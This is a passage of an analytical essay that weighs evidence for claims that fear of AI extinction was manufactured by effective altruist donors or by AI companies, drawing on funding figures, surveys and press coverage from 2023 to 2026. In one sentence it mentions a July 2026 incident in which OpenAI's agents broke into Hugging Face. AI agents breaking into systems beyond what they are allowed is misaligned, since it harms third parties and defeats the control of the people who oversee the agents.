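| Grant, then coverage | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4/3 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Memo ordering concealment | 0.2 | 0.002 | 100 | 100 to 3 | 97% |

The grant barely changes the odds that the narrative was manufactured, even though it looks incriminating, because sincere donors make grants too. Finding the memo would be much stronger evidence. It is unlikely to turn up even if the accusation is true, but that is still a hundred times more likely than if the accusation is false.

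This conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 0.002. If sincere donors sometimes order secrecy for innocent reasons, such as avoiding begging letters, the right figure might be 0.02. The memo would then multiply the odds by only 10, and the final odds would be 10 to 3, or about 77%.

Finding no memo is stronger evidence against manufacture when the search was more thorough. Here the investigator had only a 20% chance of finding one even if the narrative was manufactured, so finding none lowers the odds of manufacture from 1 to 3 to slightly better than 1 to 4. But if a court had forced the organisation to hand over its files, and a real conspiracy would have had a 90% chance of leaving such a memo in them, finding none would lower the odds to about 1 to 30.

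People can disagree about the starting odds that a narrative was manufactured. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* describes the tobacco campaign as a model that others later copied, which is a reason to start with higher odds when a company denies that its own product is harmful. The tobacco example is less relevant to people who warn about a product, especially if they also sell it.

The calculation also goes wrong if it counts the same evidence twice. Five articles about one grant are one piece of evidence if four of them copied the first. The calculation compares only two explanations, so a result that favours manufacture over sincere advocacy doesn't rule out opportunism.

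### Why a story's origin doesn't settle its truth

In 1976 the sociologist David Bloor argued that the same kinds of cause should explain both true and false beliefs. He called this the principle of symmetry, and it rules out the tempting practice of explaining one's own beliefs by the evidence and opposing beliefs by money, fashion or fear. *Imagining the thinking machine* applies the principle to popular ideas about technology, which Natale and Ballatore think scholars should study in the same way whether or not they are accurate.

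Anyone who asks who paid for warnings about AI should therefore also ask who paid for reassurance. The computer makers who told workers that their jobs were safe wanted to sell computers, but economists would still have to count jobs to find out whether the claim was true. The principle is meant to explain why people believe things, and it doesn't imply that all beliefs are equally well supported.

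Rejecting a claim because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. Bill Joy's readers faced the temptation to do this when he revealed that the Unabomber had written the passage he had quoted. Those who had found its argument reasonable before learning who wrote it had no new reason to think it wrong.

A claim's origin matters when the only reason to believe it is that someone said so. If a smoker believed cigarettes were safe because apparently independent scientists said so, learning that tobacco companies had paid those scientists removed that reason. But the payments didn't prove that cigarettes cause cancer. The evidence for that came from research on smokers, and it didn't depend on what the companies had done.

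## The claims of 2023 to 2026 that fear of AI was manufactured

Since 2023, critics have blamed the fear of AI on two groups that often oppose each other. Some say effective altruists and rationalists engineered it with donors' money. Others say AI companies spread it to sell their products, draw attention away from present harms or keep out competitors. Both accusations are about rogue AI and human extinction, and the accusers say little about machine sentience. Google, at least, discouraged belief in machine sentience in 2022, when it rejected Blake Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient and fired him.

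### The case against effective altruists and rationalists

A 2023 essay in Fast Company claimed that the narrative of annihilation by AI "did not emerge naturally" and that the rationalist and effective altruist movements had engineered it. In this account, Eliezer Yudkowsky and other rationalists raised the alarm, and effective altruists adopted it. According to the essay, the philosopher William MacAskill needed a striking danger to promote his 2022 book about protecting future generations, and he used AI. That November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, disgracing its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruism. In the essay's account, the release of ChatGPT the same month gave the movement a chance to show it had been right about AI and so recover its reputation.

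The part about MacAskill is a guess at his motives, which the essayist calls a cynical take. The stronger evidence concerns a one-sentence statement from May 2023 that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The essayist complained that effective altruists had mostly funded the organisation behind the statement, and that readers had to dig to find this out. But the essayist also had "no doubt that most EAs are earnestly alarmed by AI". Sincere people can still run a secret campaign, but their sincerity makes the accusation depend much more on the hidden funding.

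Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who is writing a book on the subject, has collected far more evidence. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, she identified the funders of two open letters. The Future of Life Institute organised the March 2023 letter, which asked laboratories to pause their most powerful systems for six months. The Center for AI Safety organised the May statement, and Weiss-Blatt reported that over 90% of its money came from Open Philanthropy. She also calculated that effective altruist organisations had spent half a billion dollars since 2014 on existential risk from AI, not counting work on privacy, fairness, jobs and other near-term concerns.

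Weiss-Blatt found the grants on the donors' own websites and in public databases, so this funding was much less hidden than that of the cigarette companies, which paid some bills through a law firm to conceal the source of the money. Still, few newspaper readers in May 2023 would have looked up who funded the Center for AI Safety. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt asks reporters to say who is issuing a warning and who pays for their work, which is a fair request whether or not the warning is true.

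She makes a different charge of concealment in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, that the movement attracted people with global poverty and then moved them on to AI. Recruits have a grievance if recruiters hid their priorities. But she also writes that in 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority area and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours declared AI the world's most pressing problem, so by then neither was hiding its interest in AI from the public.

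Weiss-Blatt also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and boasted in 2024 that ideas from the site had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Habryka had reason to exaggerate his community's importance, but he was at least partly right, since Elon Musk and Sam Altman had both publicly recommended *Superintelligence*. This is evidence that the executives inherited these ideas, and they acknowledged it openly.

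### How the total passed a billion dollars

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the accusation much more widely known. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires and the groups they fund. Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt's research, according to which the donors had given more than $1 billion.

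Weiss-Blatt explained the figure in a post on X, which is saved on a bookmarking page called *Test Information Space*. She had two summaries of grants with different totals. Neither included $665 million that belonged to the Future of Life Institute, so she added it to each.

| Summary | Grants | Future of Life Institute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | $500 million | $665 million | $1.165 billion |
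| Higher | $883 million | $665 million | $1.548 billion |

Neither summary reaches a billion dollars without the institute's $665 million. The institute received that money in 2021 as a single gift of cryptocurrency, which Weiss-Blatt calls a "shitcoin donation" in a list of her own articles. Unspent money hasn't persuaded anyone, so adding the gift to grants that other organisations had already paid out makes the campaign look bigger than it was. Counting the gift also conflicts with her earlier claim in Techdirt that Musk had supplied nearly 90% of the institute's funds, which can be true only if the cryptocurrency is left out.

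According to Roytburg, Open Philanthropy's grants also funded technical research on making AI systems do what people want, including work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Such research may make the fear seem more respectable, but it is not propaganda in any ordinary sense.

A large part of the total predates 2022. The cryptocurrency gift alone makes up 57% of the lower total and 43% of the higher one. The grants are harder to date. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that people spent about $50 million on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, while companies and others spent billions on making AI more capable. If spending on reducing these risks was no higher in any earlier year, it came to at most $350 million from 2014 to 2020.

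So the donors had money to spread the narrative before ChatGPT, but not early enough to create it. Films had already made it famous, and Fast and Horvitz found that loss of control had become a more common concern in the *New York Times* by 2016, when Open Philanthropy was only beginning its large grants. The donors' share of the field's funding later fell. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a study posted on LessWrong, found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, two years before Sacks made his accusation.

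### Did the money change public opinion?

As evidence of an effect, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money". But people who answered no may have been thinking of any kind of harm. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasise.

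The 2019 survey by Kelley and colleagues, which predates most of the campaigning, found that Americans were much more likely than South Koreans or Indians to give a worried answer about AI. The survey did not include China, so it can't show whether the gap Sacks cited is old or new. To show that the spending had an effect, Sacks would need comparable American figures from before and after it, and some reason to rule out other changes in that period, such as the arrival of chatbots in schools and offices.

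The evidence about extinction in particular goes against Sacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 report, describes research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, which found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. The foundation presumably wanted a different result, though a public that isn't worried yet also gives it a reason to ask for more money. Sacks also relied on Weiss-Blatt, whose later reporting contradicts his main claim. Reletter's *AI PANIC*, a directory entry for her newsletter, summarises an article in which she reported that years of extinction warnings had failed to concern or mobilise the public.

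Weiss-Blatt's interviews also support other explanations for the alarming coverage of 2023. A *Guardian* writer said that his article on the worst outcomes of AI had five times as many readers as the one on the best outcomes. Benj Edwards, who covered AI for the technology site *Ars Technica*, told her that everyone had grown up watching science fiction about AI taking over. A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *The AI people have been right a lot*, likewise named *2001*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and doubted that the movement could take credit for bringing the idea into the mainstream.

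Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving that month, told Roytburg that AI had enormous potential but posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed. It said it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage those risks. This explains why it gives the money, but not how the money has affected the debate.

Sacks had interests of his own. The Nerd Reich's *Silicon Valley Sacks Washington* (2025) quotes a description of him as influencing policy in Washington while still working as an investor in Silicon Valley. He favoured very light regulation, which would benefit many technology investors. The problems with his figures do not depend on his investments.

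### Paid staff, reporters and videos

The best evidence for the accusation is the donors' funding of policy staff and think tank researchers. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) quotes reporting from that October on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, through which Open Philanthropy's money reached people working on AI policy in Washington. Open Philanthropy had also given tens of millions of dollars to researchers at RAND and other influential think tanks. The blog says Open Philanthropy was laundering its money through Horizon. That charge is too strong, because Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, but an official who takes advice from a Horizon fellow may well not know who is paying the fellow.

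Funding for journalism raises a similar difficulty. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at Bloomberg, *TIME*, the *Guardian* and other outlets and pays their salaries. Its donors include Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile newsletter article, says the centre also pays an average of more than $7,600 for each article it funds, a figure taken from the centre's public accounts. A secret operation would be unlikely to publish that figure. A researcher could test for influence by comparing the fellows' articles with those of their colleagues at the same outlets, and checking whether the outlets disclosed the funding.

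By 2026 the campaigning had become very direct. The Inquirer attended a gathering in Berkeley where online video-makers were finishing an eight-week fellowship that required 60% of their output to be about AI's effects on society. All the videos on the British group ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn only about 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration in 2025 got 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The video-maker Drew Spartz said his film about an AI experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views.

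These people certainly intend to spread the narrative. They share donors and meet at the same events, which is some evidence of coordination, but Weiss-Blatt's map contains hundreds of organisations and nobody has produced a plan that they agreed to follow. Concealment is mostly unproven, because the accusers' best figures come from the donors and grantees themselves. The donors probably influenced officials and researchers, because they spent most of their money on those groups, but an effect on the wider public before 2022 is undocumented. The most useful evidence would be the correspondence between the Center for AI Safety and Open Philanthropy before the May 2023 statement. An instruction to keep the funder's name out of the publicity would be strong evidence that this episode was manufactured, but not the narrative, which already existed.

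### The case against the companies

Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, argued in the *Los Angeles Times* in March 2023 that AI start-ups wanted people to fear their products, because a product that might end the world sounds worth buying. The argument was still popular in autumn 2026. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are saying that their own work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (*Fortune*, 2026) makes the same case.

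Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, added another motive. He wrote in his 2025 letter *The Psychology of AI Doom* that companies training large models had pushed governments for regulation that would burden their competitors, including developers who let anyone download their models. A law that costs $20 million a year to comply with would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $20 billion in revenue, but would force a start-up with $10 million to close. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* calls the expected result an "AI cartel".

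AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns about the present harms of automated decisions, published *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). The article begins with the cigarette executives at the Plaza Hotel, who answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead talk about enormous future dangers to make discrimination and deepfakes look small. In his main example, from September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the May statement's warning of extinction and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had agreed to.

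Von der Leyen did echo the statement. Her speech, which Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) also cite in their review of 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, is the clearest evidence that the narrative had reached the top of government within four months. But Kayser-Bril gets important details wrong. He says that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the May statement, but they only signed it. He presents the March letter as a trick by executives, but the Future of Life Institute organised it, and Altman and Dario Amodei did not sign. He also says that earlier government documents on AI, such as American ones from 2016, never listed societal collapse among the risks. An October 2016 White House report on the future of AI did describe the fear that superintelligent machines might leave humans extinct, though it advised that this should have little influence on current policy.

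Kayser-Bril says that the executives may have agreed on the strategy at a secret meeting in spring 2023, but that they more likely saw how powerful the narrative was and opportunistically pushed ahead with it. Bareis and colleagues similarly accuse Silicon Valley's leading figures of "strategic opportunism".

In an October 2026 essay for *Prospect*, the science writer Philip Ball traces the story of dangerous artificial beings through *Frankenstein*, *Erewhon* and *R.U.R.*, and argues that the AI industry exploited these old stories to set the terms of debate. The public, he writes, has been "groomed for years" to respond with awe. But he also thinks the industry's leaders have been so successful that they now seem to believe their own myth. If so, they are not lying, and the remaining complaint is that they have too much influence over which dangers people discuss, which is a serious complaint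 even without proof of a plot.

The claim about limiting competition has the most evidence against it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was backing a political fund to fight tougher AI laws. Bareis and colleagues describe SB 1047, a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft and that would have made large companies legally liable for catastrophes. OpenAI opposed it. A company that wanted strict laws to hold back its rivals would not normally fight them. This evidence does not cover Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million in July 2026 to Public First, a political fund that supports AI safety, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. Whatever Amodei's reasons, Anthropic could benefit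 from rules that suit it better than its competitors.

The companies have had motives to use the narrative, and their leaders have repeated it. The leaders signed the May 2023 statement together, but in public. Nobody has shown that any executive who issued these warnings privately believed they were false, and the effect on sales is unknown. Jacobin notes that the warnings haven't hurt business, but the products were also getting much better. A lobbying plan or an executive's message from spring 2023 could settle the question if it recommended talking about extinction to weaken the European law then being negotiated.

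### Scott Alexander's three replies

In October 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten to the accusations against the companies. Weiss-Blatt names him among the leading rationalists, so he was defending views he shares. He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the executives were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

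For the outside experts, he cites a survey by Katja Grace and her colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. In the survey that Grace's team ran in late 2023, that first share varied from 38% to 51% depending on how the question was worded. Researchers who find the subject interesting may also have been more willing to answer.

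Even the lower figure is hard to explain as company marketing, because professors do not gain customers when OpenAI looks powerful. Alexander also lists people who made sacrifices to leave companies. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Someone who risks money to issue a warning probably believes it. Geoffrey Hinton is a weaker example. Alexander says Hinton was not affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked for Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak freely.

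This reply is much weaker against the accusation about effective altruists. Donors had spent years trying to convince universities and laboratories, so a survey of researchers taken after 2022 may partly reflect their success. Several of the former employees on Alexander's list also have ties to the movement. The evidence that the companies did not invent the fear could therefore support Sacks, although researchers may have found the arguments convincing.

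In his second reply, Alexander relies on the early warnings by Altman and Musk and on Amodei's meeting with Yudkowsky in 2013, where Amodei was more sceptical than Alexander suggests. He also repeats a story, first reported in the *New Yorker*, that Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy. Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race, and he recalls that Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei and Brockman used their money in 2025 and 2026 in ways that still resembled the two sides of that argument. Some private papers also point to sincerity. In an email of September 2017, made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk and Altman that the goal was to avoid a dictatorship run with advanced AI.

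These records make it very unlikely that the executives invented the fear to sell chatbots that did not exist yet. They do not rule out that executives who believed the warnings in 2015 chose to repeat them in 2023 because doing so helped with investors or regulators. Altman joked in June 2015 that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime, so he had both the danger and the business opportunity in mind from the start.

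The third reply, that the plots would be stupid, is only partly right. Telling the public that a product could kill everyone invites hostile laws, lawsuits and frightened customers. IBM reportedly took the opposite approach in an earlier period, insisting that its computers only did as they were told. But companies do adopt bad strategies, and a message doesn't have to work on every audience. The same claim may excite an investor and alarm a voter. The reply barely counts against the modest claim that some executives enjoy sounding important. It is strongest against the claim that all the companies planned to get themselves regulated, because OpenAI's president was paying to prevent regulation.

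### The accusations of 2026

In September 2026, President Trump joined the dispute. Amodei had called for companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk had agreed. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) reports that Trump called the warnings a hoax and promised that people would soon find out who was behind them. He gave no evidence in the posts it quotes. The *New York Post* then ran a story about Amodei's and others' ties to effective altruism.

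The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded in 1987, went further and claimed that effective altruists had premeditated a campaign for a government-imposed slowdown. It said they exploited a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, then an open letter from AI lab employees, and finally the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon in September. Thiel had been an important donor to Yudkowsky's institute, but there is no sign that he was involved in the article.

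Much of the evidence is about who once worked with, lived with or dated whom, and who has an account on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some of the links are wrong or incomplete. The Review says that Jaan Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute, but Techdirt lists him as one of five founders, and Max Tegmark is its president. The Review also identifies Hedley, whose new organisation supported the open letter, by his forum account and former jobs, but omits that Amodei had hired him at OpenAI, a more relevant connection.

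There is better evidence that people coordinated the letter. Altman said that OpenAI had taken part in the "language" of the employees' petition, according to a reporter's notes reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*. It is not clear what he meant, but he said it to journalists in the halls of Congress, so he was not keeping it secret.

The most suggestive detail is the timing. The Review says that the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his resignation, and that two people active in AI safety reposted it within 15 minutes, although his account was less than a week old and had no followers. If those times are right, some people almost certainly knew in advance. But newspapers routinely agree with a source on when to publish an exclusive interview, and someone about to resign in public may well tell sympathetic friends. The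 timing suggests that Coxon and a few others planned the announcement, but it does not connect them with the Hugging Face incident or Amodei's essay.

Messages between Coxon, the people who reposted him and the organisers of the letter could show whether they had a shared plan and agreed to hide it. Those messages would be relevant only to the events of 2026. The article also cites forum accounts opened in 2014 and 2015, which show that some of these people had been discussing AI under their own names for more than a decade.
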